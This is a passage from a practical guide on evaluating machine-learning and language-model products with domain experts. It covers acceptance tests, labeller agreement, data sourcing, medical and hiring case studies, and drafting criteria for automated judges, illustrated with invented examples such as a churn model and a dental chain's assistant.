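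The threshold rule assumes that the model's probabilities are calibrated, as *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) points out. About 5% of the customers with a predicted probability of 5% should actually cancel. A model can rank customers correctly and still give them all probabilities twice as high as they should be, in which case the staff will make too many calls. The data scientist can check calibration on data from past months. The client should also consider costs that don't appear on a timesheet. For example, a call may remind a contented customer that she is paying for something she hardly uses, which would make false alarms more expensive and raise the threshold.

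### Showing experts where a model fails

Other subject experts, like DeltaTribe's analysts, have wanted more than a score. For *Are Metrics Enough?*, Suh, Appleby and colleagues (2022) asked seven data scientists and six subject experts at a large pharmaceutical company what they would need to know before recommending a regression model, which predicts a quantity such as a price. The data scientists brought up performance measures a median of 11 times in their interviews, and the experts a median of 3.5 times.

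The experts wanted to know where a score came from, what the best and worst possible scores were, and when the model would fail. One expert, discussing a model that predicts water quality, pointed out that people would drink the water. Another said that data scientists could win experts over by explaining why a new model was better than the existing method.

Both sides also described problems caused by not agreeing on a standard. A data scientist recalled presenting the best result of several months' work, only for the experts to ask whether the error wasn't still too large. An expert said his side had supplied all the variables and data the data scientists needed, and he couldn't see why the model still fell short.

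Suh and colleagues used the interviews to draw up nine guidelines for presenting a model, including comparing it with current practice and with a very simple model, connecting overall measures to individual cases, and pointing out its weaknesses. About six months later, they tried the guidelines on four of the six experts. Each expert saw two presentations and had to choose between an old and a new model in each. The first, about the fuel consumption of cars, gave a table of error measures. The second, about house prices, added definitions, a description of the data, charts, and examples in which the new model did worse than the old one.

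The experts rated how helpful each addition was from 1 to 7. The examples of failure averaged 6.75, more than the definitions or the description of the data. A coloured grid showing how large the errors were for different groups of houses got 7 from everyone. A bar chart of individual errors got only 2.75, because the two models looked alike in it.

These ratings show what four people liked but don't measure whether their decisions improved. All four saw the plain presentation first. The new model was better both times, so the study can't show whether the guidelines would help an expert reject a bad model. Three of the six researchers worked at the company, which has since begun to adopt the guidelines.

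The high rating for examples of failure still matters, because a data scientist who wants approval will be tempted to leave them out. At DeltaTribe, the team could have brought ten customers from the top of the list who had stayed and ten from the bottom who had left. Parth and Charles might have recognized some of them and known why the model was wrong about them. Discussing these customers would have taken most of the hour, but Parth and Charles would have learned far more about the model than they did from a list of factors.

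### Requirements beyond accuracy

A model can pass any threshold for precision and recall and still be too slow, too hard to explain or much worse for one group than for another. In the interviews that Nahar and Lewis published in 2021, model builders rarely received requirements beyond accuracy and data security. Fifteen of the 45 interviewees mentioned security or privacy, typically because the law or the data's owner required it. Three had received a limit on response time and one a limit on memory. Only two people from model teams had received fairness requirements, while nine others said fairness wasn't a concern for them yet. Two interviewees reported problems integrating or running a model after a team had ignored qualities such as speed.

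Practitioners can usually name such qualities if someone asks. The ten people interviewed in *Non-functional Requirements for Machine Learning* (2021) named many, but said they had trouble identifying and measuring them for their own products. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 188 practitioners conducted in early 2022. Given a list of options, 43% ticked reliability as playing a major role in their projects and 38% ticked explainability. About 11% said their projects considered no such qualities, and only 13% monitored fairness once a model was in use. These figures look better than those from the interviews partly because it is easier to tick a quality than to remember receiving a requirement for it.

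More recent interviews suggest that the handling of fairness hasn't improved much. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners with projects in 23 countries. Sixteen left fairness out when weighing performance, usability and deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and four put it first. Twelve did little or nothing to evaluate it, and ten had no official documentation of fairness requirements. One participant called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake", and another believed that a model was fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

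The sample includes many researchers and differs too much from Nahar and Lewis's to show a trend. But most of these practitioners could give examples of unfairness from their own work, so ignorance is only part of the explanation. One manager, whose team did measure fairness, told Boufaied and colleagues that it would lose priority unless it became an explicit product requirement, which the client will often have to set.

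A client who asks for a "fair" model needs to say what fair means, because that depends on what happens to the people the model flags. At the dental chain, a flagged patient gets a helpful reminder, so the director should check that the model doesn't miss far more absentees among, say, older patients than among younger ones. If the clinics instead gave a second patient the same slot, a flagged patient who turned up would have to wait. The director would then need to check which groups get the most false alarms, and a model could pass either check while failing the other.

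The newest evidence on response times is more reassuring. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task in several steps, often using other software. In their survey, 17% of those with agents in use or in a pilot had set no limit on response time. Of the 20 agents the researchers examined closely, 15 could run in the background, some of them overnight, so their users didn't need an answer in seconds. Speed was a serious problem for voice agents, which have to keep up with a conversation.

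Nahar and Lewis suggest a checklist to bring up qualities that people would otherwise forget. It works best if it puts questions to the client and allows "this doesn't matter" as an answer. For the dental chain, it might look like this:

| Quality | Question for the client | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | When does somebody need the result? | The list is on the screen by 9 a.m. |
| Fairness | Who is worse off if the model is wrong about them? | The list catches at least half of the absentees in every age group |
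| Explainability | What will somebody do with the reason? | The receptionist sees one reason for each name, such as two recent missed appointments |
| Reliability | What happens when the product fails? | Receptionists phone everyone who missed their previous appointment |
| Privacy | Who may see the prediction? | Only staff at the patient's own clinic |

Going through such a list takes an hour or two, but every requirement the client adds takes work to build and test. Requirements also need careful wording. *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026) offers a guideline for writing explainability requirements, based on earlier literature, interviews with three developers and a survey about which properties developers find most useful. The guideline should help a developer understand what to build, but a receptionist may still not understand the resulting explanation. The simplest way to find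 out is to show him one.

### Writing the acceptance test before training

An acceptance test is a set of success criteria, together with the data and procedure for checking them. The client and the AI team should write it before anyone trains a model, because afterwards both have reasons to settle for whatever the model achieved. The data scientists working for DeltaTribe, who were judging their own work, grew less disappointed in their models over time even though the scores hadn't improved. They may have been right to be less disappointed.

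Nobody knows in advance what a model can achieve, so a team that guesses at a target percentage might pick one that is impossible or trivial. But the costs of contacting a customer and of losing one don't depend on the model, and neither does the performance of the client's current method.

Current practice is therefore the place to start. Suppose DeltaTribe found that its 2,700 monthly contacts reached 400 of the 500 cancellers. At the invented prices above, these contacts are worth 400 × $200 − 2,700 × $10, or $53,000 a month. A list of 1,000 names costs $10,000 to work through, so it has to include 315 cancellers to be worth as much. That is a precision of 31.5%, only slightly better than the 30% that disappointed the director. If current practice already reached all 500 cancellers, the list would need 415. (Neither figure allows for the cost of building the model.)

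A count of recorded cancellations would miss customers whom the staff persuaded to stay. If the staff contacted 400 customers who were going to cancel and one in five changed their minds, the records would show only 320 cancellations. DeltaTribe would then underestimate how many cancellers its current practice reaches and set the target too low.

The teams building agents that Pan and colleagues interviewed often made this kind of comparison, measuring how long a task took with the agent and with the alternative. They reported that even agents that took minutes were about ten times faster than people. Time is easy to measure, which may be one reason 80% of the survey's respondents gave productivity as a reason for building an agent and only 12% gave reducing risk. But a faster answer isn't necessarily better, and judging text requires a different kind of written criteria.

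The test should also link the model's performance to the product and the business. A model might find 400 cancellers, but the staff might have time to call only half of them, or might call them all and persuade none. Each step needs its own measure. For DeltaTribe, a test on one page could have said:

| What to check | Agreed before training |
|---|---|
| Data | The latest three months, which the data scientists don't use until the final test |
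| Model | The top 1,000 names each month include at least 315 cancellers on average |
| Warning time | A canceller counts only if she appears on the list at least 30 days before she leaves |
| Groups | The list catches at least half of the cancellers in each line of business |
| Product | Staff contact at least 900 of the 1,000 customers within two weeks |
| Business | In a pilot, fewer of the contacted customers cancel than of similar customers whom nobody contacts |
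| Decision | Jasper decides, and changes a target only if a cost has changed |

Writing this would probably take two or three meetings, most of them about costs. The data scientists couldn't train on three months of recent data, at least until the test was over, which would be a real loss in training the model whose records the company overwrote every day.

The pilot takes the longest. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 customers on the list would cancel if left alone, and the staff contact a random half of the list. About 150 of the customers they don't contact should leave. If the calls persuade one in five would-be cancellers to stay, about 120 of the contacted customers should leave. In a single month, chance could turn this gap of 30 into anything from about 3 to 57, so the pilot should run for perhaps three months. Meanwhile, DeltaTribe would lose about 30 customers a month whom a call might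 have kept. It could leave fewer than half of the listed customers uncontacted, but a clear answer would then take longer.

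## Getting data, labels and knowledge from domain experts

The one-page test for DeltaTribe assumed that the company could set aside three months of reliable records. Many teams can't count on that. In the interviews Nahar and Lewis published in 2021, disputes about training data came up more often than any other problem between teams. In almost every project, the data scientists wanted more or better data.

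One likely reason is that the people who supply data are rarely affected by its faults. If a receptionist at the dental chain picks the wrong code, it makes no difference to his day, but the data scientist may lose a week working out why the records make no sense. Suppliers also find it hard to judge what a model needs. One data scientist was expected to build a model from a spreadsheet with 50 rows, which is too few to test a model reliably. Fifty of the dental chain's bookings, for example, would include about five missed appointments. If the data scientist held back ten rows for testing, she would expect only one missed appointment among them, and with one, the model's recall could only be 0% or 100%. The request may still have seemed reasonable to the sender, since a new employee could learn a lot from 50 well-chosen cases.

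### Who can ask for better data

What a data scientist can do about poor data depends largely on where it comes from. Nahar and Lewis found three arrangements: the product team provides the data, the model's builders get it from outside, or the builders use data from elsewhere in their own organization. The table splits outside data into purchased data and public data sets, because a team can make demands of a supplier it pays but not when it downloads a public data set.

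| Source of the data | Organizations | Who has the power | Typical trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product team | 7 | The product team | Too few rows, one snapshot with no updates, no direct contact with whoever collected the data |
| Public data sets | 5 | Nobody on the project | Errors, thin documentation, nobody to ask |
| A firm hired to collect or label data | 6 | The team building the model | Vague instructions and unstated assumptions |
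| Elsewhere in the same organization | 13 | The department that owns the data | Other priorities, security rules, unannounced changes |

(Three of the 28 organizations appear in two rows.)

Data scientists can have trouble getting data even from colleagues at their own company. One team struggled to get any from its company's data warehouse staff because the project's contribution to profits was hard to measure. This problem is hard to solve, since the project needs the data to show its value. Teams that do get access may find far more data than they can understand. One data scientist described shared tables with 4,000 or 10,000 columns, to which other teams added whatever they liked. Explaining 10,000 columns at one minute each would take an expert more than four working weeks.

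The teams that hired their own suppliers were noticeably more satisfied, but they had to explain clearly what they wanted. One of them gave several labelling companies the same specification and got widely different labels because the specification wasn't clear enough. Another interviewee admitted that the people collecting the data weren't always told what the project was for, and didn't always understand it when they were.

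### What an hour with an expert can prevent

The people Nahar and Lewis interviewed almost never found written descriptions of the data sufficient, so they needed someone who knew the data to explain it. One data scientist wanted a week or two of constant contact with such a person, saying that otherwise "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it".

Suppose the dental chain's booking system has a column called "contacts". The data scientist thinks it counts the reminders a patient got before the appointment, but receptionists add to it when they phone a patient who hasn't turned up. A high number in the old records therefore reliably indicates a missed appointment, and a model trained on them might seem to catch 95 absentees out of 100. Testing won't expose the mistake, because the test records have the same column. On the first morning the model is used, every patient on the next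 day's schedule has a zero in that column, so the model's list of likely absentees is close to useless. By then, the length of the list, the receptionists' working hours and the director's budget all depend on the misreading.

The practice manager could have prevented this with a one-sentence answer if somebody had asked her when receptionists fill in the column. The data scientist can train a rough model, find the twenty columns it relies on most, and ask the manager about only those.

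Even that needs some of the manager's time. Park, Wang and colleagues (2021) began *Facilitating Knowledge Sharing from Domain Experts to Data Scientists* by interviewing four data scientists who built models for text at an international technology company. All four often needed experts' help but found them busy. One got about an hour a week with experts. The data scientists therefore spent a long time preparing, for example by collecting texts that the model had labelled wrongly.

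The data scientists also used the hour with experts differently. One watched experts label texts line by line and explain what they were looking at. Another, who worked on legal texts, found such explanations hard to turn into anything a model could use, and instead had the experts change a text as little as possible until the model changed its label. They then discussed why the label had changed, which narrowed the conversation to the few words that mattered. An introductory lecture on the field's main concepts helped one data scientist settle some questions alone.

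*Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority* (Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, 2024) identifies an obstacle besides time, which is how a company organizes its experts' work. The researchers spent four years with developers at a fashion company and compared two projects by the same developers. In one project the developers got what they needed from the experts, and in the other they didn't. According to the paper, they did better when it was clear whose job a task was, when the task was central to that job, and when everyone did it in much the same way.

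Two projects can't show which of these conditions mattered most, but a team can check all three before it starts. At the dental chain, recording cancellations is a minor part of a receptionist's job, and the twelve clinics may each do it differently. One practice manager's account could therefore be accurate only for her own clinic, so the data scientist should visit at least two or three clinics.

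The fashion company's developers had no authority over the experts, and Narayanan and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that complaining to an expert's boss tends to backfire. Experts may also hold back what they know because they fear the software will replace them. Only the client, not the AI team, can credibly promise that it won't, and she should do so before the first interview if it is true.

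### Testing whether a labelling instruction is clear

Experts also supply labels, and a team can measure how clearly it has asked for them. Suppose that the practice manager and a senior receptionist separately label the 100 cancellations from the dental chain's three-week test, using the same written instruction:

| | Receptionist: missed | Receptionist: cancelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager: missed** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
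| **Manager: cancelled** | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases out of 100, but two people who never looked at the records would agree on some too. Each of them chose "missed" half the time. By chance alone, both would say "missed" in 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, of cases and both would say "cancelled" in another 25%, so they would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved:

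kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. With only 100 cases, the true value could plausibly be between about 0.44 and 0.76, so a small rise after somebody rewrites the instruction may be due to chance.

Kappa is most useful when one answer is rare. Suppose both labellers say "missed" in 5 cases and "cancelled" in 75, and their 20 disagreements are again split evenly. They still agree 80% of the time. But each now says "cancelled" in 85% of cases, so chance alone would produce 74.5% agreement, and kappa is only 0.22. Of the 25 cases that at least one of them called "missed", they agreed on only five.

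Disagreement between labellers also affects what a model's score means. In the first example, the receptionist would score 80% against the manager's labels. If the data scientist's model scores 90% against them, it may have learned some of the manager's personal labelling habits.

Low agreement can come from a poor instruction, a careless labeller or a real difference of professional opinion, and kappa doesn't distinguish between them. The direction of the disagreements can help identify the cause. If the manager had said "missed" in all 20 disputed cases, kappa would hardly change (0.62), but the labellers would probably be reading one phrase differently. For example, they might disagree about whether a voicemail left on Sunday morning, more than 24 hours before a Monday afternoon appointment, counts as 24 hours' notice if nobody hears it until the clinic opens.

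The two labellers should then talk through the disputed cases. If an extra sentence in the instruction settles most of them, the instruction was the problem, and the team should test the new version on 100 fresh cases. To check for carelessness, the team can give each labeller 30 of the old cases again two weeks later. A labeller who often contradicts her earlier answers was either careless or working from records that contain too little information to decide.

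If both labellers are consistent, understand each other and still disagree, rewording won't help. The manager may think a patient who arrived too late to be treated missed the appointment, while the receptionist thinks the patient came. The director can settle this, but in other fields there may be nobody with the authority to decide. The data scientist can then keep both labels, because a majority vote would hide the disagreement, and report the model's score separately for the disputed cases.

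A team can also raise agreement by asking for less detail. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction, not an Objective Truth* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) describes a model that sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. When its developers merged the labels into five types and trained a new model, accuracy rose to 92%. That is an improvement only if the people choosing a rover's landing site don't need the lost distinctions.

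### When the experts aren't sure either

In 2019, radiologists at a large American hospital discovered how much their labels varied. *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) is based on 11 months of watching them evaluate five AI tools for reading medical images. The tools' developers had reported excellent results, mostly as AUC, the chance that a tool gives a randomly chosen case of disease a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A tool that estimates the age of a child's bones from a hand X-ray had a reported AUC of 0.989.

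All five tools did worse than expected in the hospital's own trials. One that outlined brain tumours included "half the scalp". To find out why, the radiologists looked at an outline drawn by their own expert. They found patchy areas in it and began describing how they would each have drawn it quite differently. Their field had several standards for outlining tumours, which gave different results. Bone age estimates also vary, because radiologists use different reference atlases and the same radiologist may give a different answer on another day. One radiologist said she had no idea how good she and her colleagues were.

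Uncertain labels can't explain every failure. The tool that marked scalp as tumour was wrong by any standard, and its developers had trained it on much cleaner images than the hospital's. But when a tool and an expert differ by a few millimetres or a few months, a hospital with only the expert's opinion to compare against can't tell which is wrong.

How experts produce labels matters, as do their qualifications. The developers of a tool that reads mammograms had radiologists judge each image without seeing the patient's earlier ones, to make the comparison with the tool fair. In the clinic, ignoring earlier images would be malpractice. Lebovitz and colleagues also list biopsies as the source of this tool's labels, so the missing images may have affected what the tool learned less than they affected the claim that it outperformed radiologists.

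Biopsies and long-term records make better labels than opinions, but they cost more and take longer. In the trials of the two breast cancer tools, the hospital relied on a single radiologist's judgement for most cases and used biopsies or a three-month follow-up where available. One radiologist pointed out that it takes at least a year to find out whether a negative result was wrong.

The hospital nevertheless went ahead with three of the tools. The radiologists disliked their current way of measuring brain tumours so much that "almost anything would be an improvement", and they hoped the bone-age tool might improve a method they already distrusted. The third tool only moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every one. The hospital held back on the two breast cancer tools because it couldn't show a benefit that justified the risk. Doubt about the experts'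 labels can therefore be a reason for or against adopting a tool, depending on what it would replace and who checks for its mistakes.

In *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (2023), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina later advised managers to look beyond performance reports and find out what labels a tool learned from. Managers may struggle to do so, because according to Högberg and colleagues, the field had no standard way in 2026 of documenting labeling choices, including who supplied the labels.

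### A hiring system and the recruiters it was meant to correct

Developers of hiring software have tried to leave out experts, who may be unreliable, but ended up combining the model with the experts' judgement. For *Hiring Algorithms* (2019), van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman observed seven months of recruitment at a multinational they call MultiCo, where more than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 trainee positions. The vendor promised software that would remove subjectivity and bias. Forty of MultiCo's top performers played computer games designed to measure traits such as assertiveness, and the model scored applicants on how closely their traits matched those of the top performers.

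But MultiCo had chosen its top performers by their appraisal scores, which usually depend heavily on managers' opinions. If MultiCo's did, the software was trained on much the same kind of judgement it was supposed to correct.

MultiCo's recruiters had planned to reject everyone below a fixed score, but they soon lowered it for programmes with few applicants and sometimes let through a candidate who had missed it by one point. A sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had proved himself in the job but failed the games. Other managers worried that the software would select people who were all alike, so they began looking for qualities it didn't measure.

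In spring 2019, the analytics manager presented results showing that human assessors had rejected candidates with match scores of 92%. The HR manager asked whether the software worked, and the analytics manager asked whether the human assessment did. A mismatch between the two couldn't show which was wrong. To find out, MultiCo needed to know how the people it hired performed later.

One group of MultiCo's candidates had gone through to the next stage without being filtered by the software, and the analytics manager complained that this had contaminated her data. But if MultiCo had hired some low scorers from this group, it could have seen how they did in the job, which it can never do with people the software rejects. A company could arrange this deliberately by letting through a small random share of low scorers, though this would mean some extra interviews.

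van den Broek (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence at Work*, draws on three years with a hiring-software vendor and its main client, probably including the same fieldwork, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence. VU Amsterdam's *Practical tips for AI development* describes a complex tool for matching candidates to jobs that failed because it didn't fit the way recruiters worked. A simpler tool succeeded by pointing out candidates whom recruiters had overlooked.

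### How developers see the experts

*The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development* (Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan, 2022) is based on interviews with 68 developers building products for places with few resources. The developers depended on experts such as farmers and radiologists for data, but treated them as data collectors and gave them repetitive, standardized tasks. When the data were poor, the developers blamed the experts for being lazy, corrupt or unwilling to follow instructions, and tried to discipline them.

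The developers had good reason to want standardized work, because a model can't learn much from records in which everyone uses the same code differently. Some of their complaints may also have been true, but the interviews covered only their side.

The dental chain shows how such a complaint can go wrong. A developer could blame the receptionists' habit with the cancellation code on carelessness or dishonesty and send them on a training course. But they do it to spare patients the fee, so a separate "waive the fee" button would probably improve the data more than training would. The developer will think of the button only if he asks the receptionists why they do it.

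Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan want developers to treat experts as full technical partners who help create both the data and the model. Published research suggests that this is rare. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers about machine-learning systems that used words like "domain expert" in their titles. Experts provided data for training or testing in 37 instances, but helped decide what the system should predict in only four. Only 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase of the work. (Academic papers may leave out informal conversations, and companies may work differently.)

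"Expert" also covered a wide range of people. Of the papers, 51 didn't define it explicitly, and the "experts in biology" in one were three graduate students and an undergraduate. Papers that gave a basis for expertise usually used education or a job title, which can exclude people who know more about the case at hand. Díaz and Smith describe a study in which social work students and members of the local community labelled tweets that might predict violence. The community members recognized details of gang interactions that the students missed despite their training for the task. Two of those students might have agreed almost perfectly while missing the same details, so a high kappa doesn't show that a team chose the right labellers.

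The papers rarely mentioned paying experts, and there is little newer research on it, although demand for skilled labellers has grown. An investigation published by the Pulitzer Center analysed thousands of job postings from Mindrift, a company that recruits highly skilled people to train AI systems. It found that the postings came with no promise of work, and it argues that such companies use their pools of recruits to win contracts from large technology firms. The investigation covers one part of the market, and little of it applies to experts already on a client's payroll, whose problem is more often that the project comes on top of their normal job.

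### Paying for time and writing things down

The simplest remedy is to budget for the experts' hours. One of Nahar and Lewis's interviewees recommended planning for substantial access to experts early in the project. If the dental chain's practice manager gave two hours a week for twelve weeks, that would come to three working days. At the $800 a day used for the three-week test, this would cost $2,400, or 6% of the $40,000 the list would cost to build. The director also has to find somebody to cover the front desk, or the manager will cancel whenever the clinic is busy.

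Giving experts credit for their work is easier than finding them more time for it. The AI team can record who defined each label, tell the experts what changed because of their advice, and give them a say in any changes to the definitions. None of the studies tested whether this improves the data, but experts who never hear how their work was used have little reason to do more.

A written data agreement helps most when the data come from another department or company. Nahar and Lewis were surprised to find so few of these agreements, even where a team had hired its supplier. One page would be enough for the dental chain's bookings. It could say that the supplier of the booking system sends all twelve clinics' records every night, including the time of each cancellation, and gives two weeks' notice before changing a code. It should also name a person who answers questions about the columns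 within two days. The director, who pays the supplier, would need to get the page signed, because a data scientist would lack the bargaining power.

Labellers need training as well as instructions, ideally starting with what the product is for. Two of the interviewees suggested training sessions and one suggested measuring agreement. A two-hour session and a test on 100 cases, at two minutes each, would take each labeller less than a day. The trainer should ask labellers about disputed cases before giving the official answer. Otherwise they may just learn to repeat it, and a real disagreement will disappear from the data unresolved.

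Automated checks can catch changes that nobody announced. With 1,000 appointments a week and a 10% absence rate, the number of missed appointments will nearly always fall between 70 and 130 if nothing has changed. A program could alert the data scientist when the number falls outside that range. The cause might be a new cancellation code or a flu outbreak, so she still needs to call someone at a clinic. The check would also have missed the problem with the "contacts" column, because the column's contents hadn't changed.

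Other tools are meant to record an expert's knowledge so that data scientists can consult it later. Park and colleagues built one for text projects, called Ziva. It picks a small, varied sample of texts. The expert sorts out the main concepts and gives a reason for each label, either by marking the important words, cutting the text down to what matters, or editing it until the label would change. The seven data scientists who saw the results found them useful for learning about a field and thought the tool could reduce the burden on experts.

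The test was fairly easy because the 100 people playing the experts explained restaurant reviews. They reported little mental strain, but a lawyer explaining a contract might find it much harder to say which words matter. The most familiar method, marking important words, made people feel most successful but also more stressed than the alternatives.

Ziva dates from before teams could start with a capable language model, which may need few labelled examples or none. The experts' recorded reasons could still be useful, because a team can put them into a prompt or use them to check answers. Collecting them still takes experts' time, however, and the developers of the university's teaching chatbot had to collect data from lecturers who had little time to spare.

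## Writing evaluation criteria with experts for language-model products

The dental chain can check its list of likely absentees by seeing who turns up, but it has no such check for the assistant that answers patients' questions. If the patient with the swelling jaw asks what a filling costs, the assistant might give the price and offer an appointment on Thursday. It might instead leave out the price and tell him to phone the clinic at once, or it might give both answers in five paragraphs. A dentist and a practice manager might well rank these answers differently.

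Somebody who knows dentistry therefore has to write down what makes a good answer. If the assistant answers 1,000 messages a week, nobody at the clinics will have time to check each answer against those criteria. Many teams now use an automated judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs against the criteria. *EvalAssist* (2025), which introduces a tool for setting up such judges, says they are attractive partly because they don't need reference answers and non-technical people can easily understand them. But some of the experts who helped build a university's teaching chatbot in the summer of 2025 found automated judges confusing.

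### A chatbot that advises lecturers

Consultants at the university's teaching centre advise lecturers in confidence. Three developers wanted a chatbot that would give the same kind of advice. They needed examples of good consultations to train the model and to compare with its answers. Szymanski and colleagues describe three attempts to get these examples.

The developers first hoped to record real consultations, which took place every day. But each lecturer would have had to consent, some might have stayed away, and the centre saw no direct benefit, so the project manager decided not to pursue the idea. The developers then recorded staged consultations, but could recruit only four people. The transcripts were full of filler words that took a long time to remove, and people don't talk to a consultant the way they type to a chatbot.

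For the third attempt, the developers reversed the roles. They built a simulated lecturer, a chatbot that describes a teaching problem and asks follow-up questions. They paid 18 experts by the hour to type the consultant's replies whenever it suited them, and the experts produced more than 130 dialogues. An automated judge rated the simulated lecturer's questions good to excellent on qualities including the breadth of its concerns. Yet one expert found that the problems started to repeat after two or three conversations. A judge that scores each dialogue separately could easily miss this repetition, which only shows up across several dialogues.

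The dialogues were useful for testing, but they were too few and too similar to train a model. The team therefore generated 1,000 synthetic dialogues that imitated the experts' ones. It had no time to check these directly, and looked only at what the chatbot produced after training on them. At five minutes each, an expert could have read 30 of the synthetic dialogues in only two and a half hours, with a 96% chance of finding at least one example of any fault that affected one dialogue in ten.

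The developers also drafted the evaluation criteria themselves at first, using online advice about good consultations, but the results were too generic. The project manager guessed that such criteria would get them to six out of ten and that experts could raise the score to about nine. The team held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts. They edited the draft criteria in a shared document, compared the chatbot's answers with the judge's scores, and finally tried the chatbot.

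When the experts disagreed with the judge's scores, they tried to clarify the wording, adjust the scales and add context. But they couldn't rerun the judge during the workshop to see whether a new wording changed any scores, so they made only minor edits. One expert asked for this kind of live testing, which tools like EvalAssist provide.

The team then asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers, so that their ratings could be compared with the judge's. For each rating, an expert had to read a whole conversation, decide which criteria applied, and give a score and a reason. This was too tedious, so the developers took over the rating. They believed the workshops had taught them how an expert would apply the criteria.

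They may have been right, but Szymanski and colleagues give no figures for how often the experts, the developers and the judge agreed. The developers adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to people's ratings. Some of those ratings were the developers' own, so the judge may have ended up matching their idea of what experts want. An expert could have tested this by rating twenty of the same conversations without seeing the developers' scores.

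The judge's scores were also unstable. The technical lead could make them consistent by turning off the randomness in the model's output, but they could still change when he added to the instructions.

The developers paid less attention to criteria on which nearly every answer got a perfect score, because these didn't show whether their chatbot was better than a standard GPT model. This makes sense for comparing two models, but not for deciding whether a product is safe to release. Even if every model passed "never quotes a price that isn't on the price list" this month, the dental chain would still want to know if next month's model failed it.

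### What the work was like for the experts

The experts at the workshops were evaluating the criteria the judge used to score the chatbot, but several kept slipping back into describing what they wanted from the chatbot. One said it took her a minute to work out "what we were actually evaluating", and another would have liked to see the criteria beforehand. Seeing sample scores with the judge's explanations helped.

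The developers could perhaps have used this slip. Criteria can start from what an expert wants from a chatbot, and someone else can turn that into instructions for an automated judge. A dentist can object to an answer about a swollen jaw without knowing what an automated judge is.

Typing replies to the simulated lecturer was tiring too. One expert worked for 15 to 20 minutes at a time and looked for the more interesting problems to stay engaged. If many experts chose problems this way, the data would contain too few replies to the dull questions that lecturers ask most often. The same expert suggested speaking the replies instead.

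This expert also joked uneasily about giving the simulator "all my tips and tricks" while it was trying to take the job. Most of the experts didn't think a chatbot could replace them, because lecturers sometimes come to them with problems that could harm their careers and need somebody they can trust. Their other reasons for taking part included curiosity and pay. One said they had been the most sceptical person in many meetings about AI and were glad the team had asked for that view.

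Szymanski and colleagues recommend telling experts before they start whether their contributions will go into training, testing or the finished product, and letting them review any synthetic copies. This is much easier at the start, because once a team has turned 130 dialogues into 1,000 and trained a model on them, it can hardly remove one consultant's tips.

### Why criteria change as people read answers

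Experts often can't say what they want until they have seen some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine practitioners use a tool that suggests criteria, has the user mark answers good or bad, and picks the automated checks that best match those marks. The task was to have a language model pull the names of well-known people and things from 100 tweets.

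The participants needed criteria to grade the answers, but they also discovered criteria as they graded. Some added a criterion after seeing a new kind of mistake, and others reinterpreted one they already had. Two participants had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers they wanted to require only that most were.

Even a criterion that sounded precise could mean two things. Everyone wanted the answers to contain no hashtags. One participant meant that if a tweet included "#Nike", the model should ignore Nike altogether. Another was happy for the model to list Nike without the hash sign. The tool gave both participants the same check for the hash sign, which suited only the second. A more capable model could not have fixed this without knowing what each participant meant.

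Shankar and colleagues doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria if they had more time, because the changes to the criteria depended on what the model produced. They compare this with teachers who revise a marking scheme as they mark. However, their participants were developers who spent up to 40 minutes on a task that most had no stake in. A dentist probably has firmer views about swollen jaws than these developers had about their task. The criteria at the university workshops changed only slightly, but this is weak evidence that they were stable, because the experts couldn't test their edits.

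All this seems to conflict with writing an acceptance test before anyone builds the model, as DeltaTribe should have done. The team can still agree in advance on anything that doesn't depend on the answers, such as which mistakes are unacceptable, how many other mistakes it can tolerate, and who decides. It can then read a first batch of answers, write the criteria, and finalize them before testing the product on new answers.

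The team should be able to change criteria later, but it needs to be able to tell a better criterion from a lower standard. The change from "all" to "most" may have corrected a needlessly strict rule, or the participants may have got used to what the model could do. It may help to ask whether anyone would want the change if every answer had passed the old version. If the team makes the change, it should regrade the old answers. Otherwise nobody will know whether a higher score comes from a better product or an easier test.

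### Making "safe and helpful" testable

The dental chain could start with 300 real patient messages, including a higher share of awkward ones than usual. The assistant answers all of them, and the team sets 200 answers aside unread. A dentist and the practice manager separately read the other 100, mark each one pass or fail, and write a sentence about each failure. They don't need any criteria yet. At a minute per answer, each of them needs less than two hours, preferably split into 20-minute sittings.

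The product manager then groups the failures. Suppose there are 31:

- In 12, the assistant ignored a warning sign or mentioned it too late.
- In nine, the price was wrong or missing.
- In six, the answer was too long.
- The other four had nothing in common.

Ordinary software can compare prices with the price list and count words. The participants in the study by Shankar and colleagues generally preferred code for such checks, partly because they could read it and see what it did. Only the warning signs need an automated judge, and the team had started with nothing more specific than "the answer is safe and helpful". It takes a few drafts to turn this into a criterion that a judge can apply:

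| Draft | Criterion | Case that shows the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The answer is safe and helpful | The assistant gives the price and mentions the swelling in its last line. The manager passes the answer and the dentist fails it |
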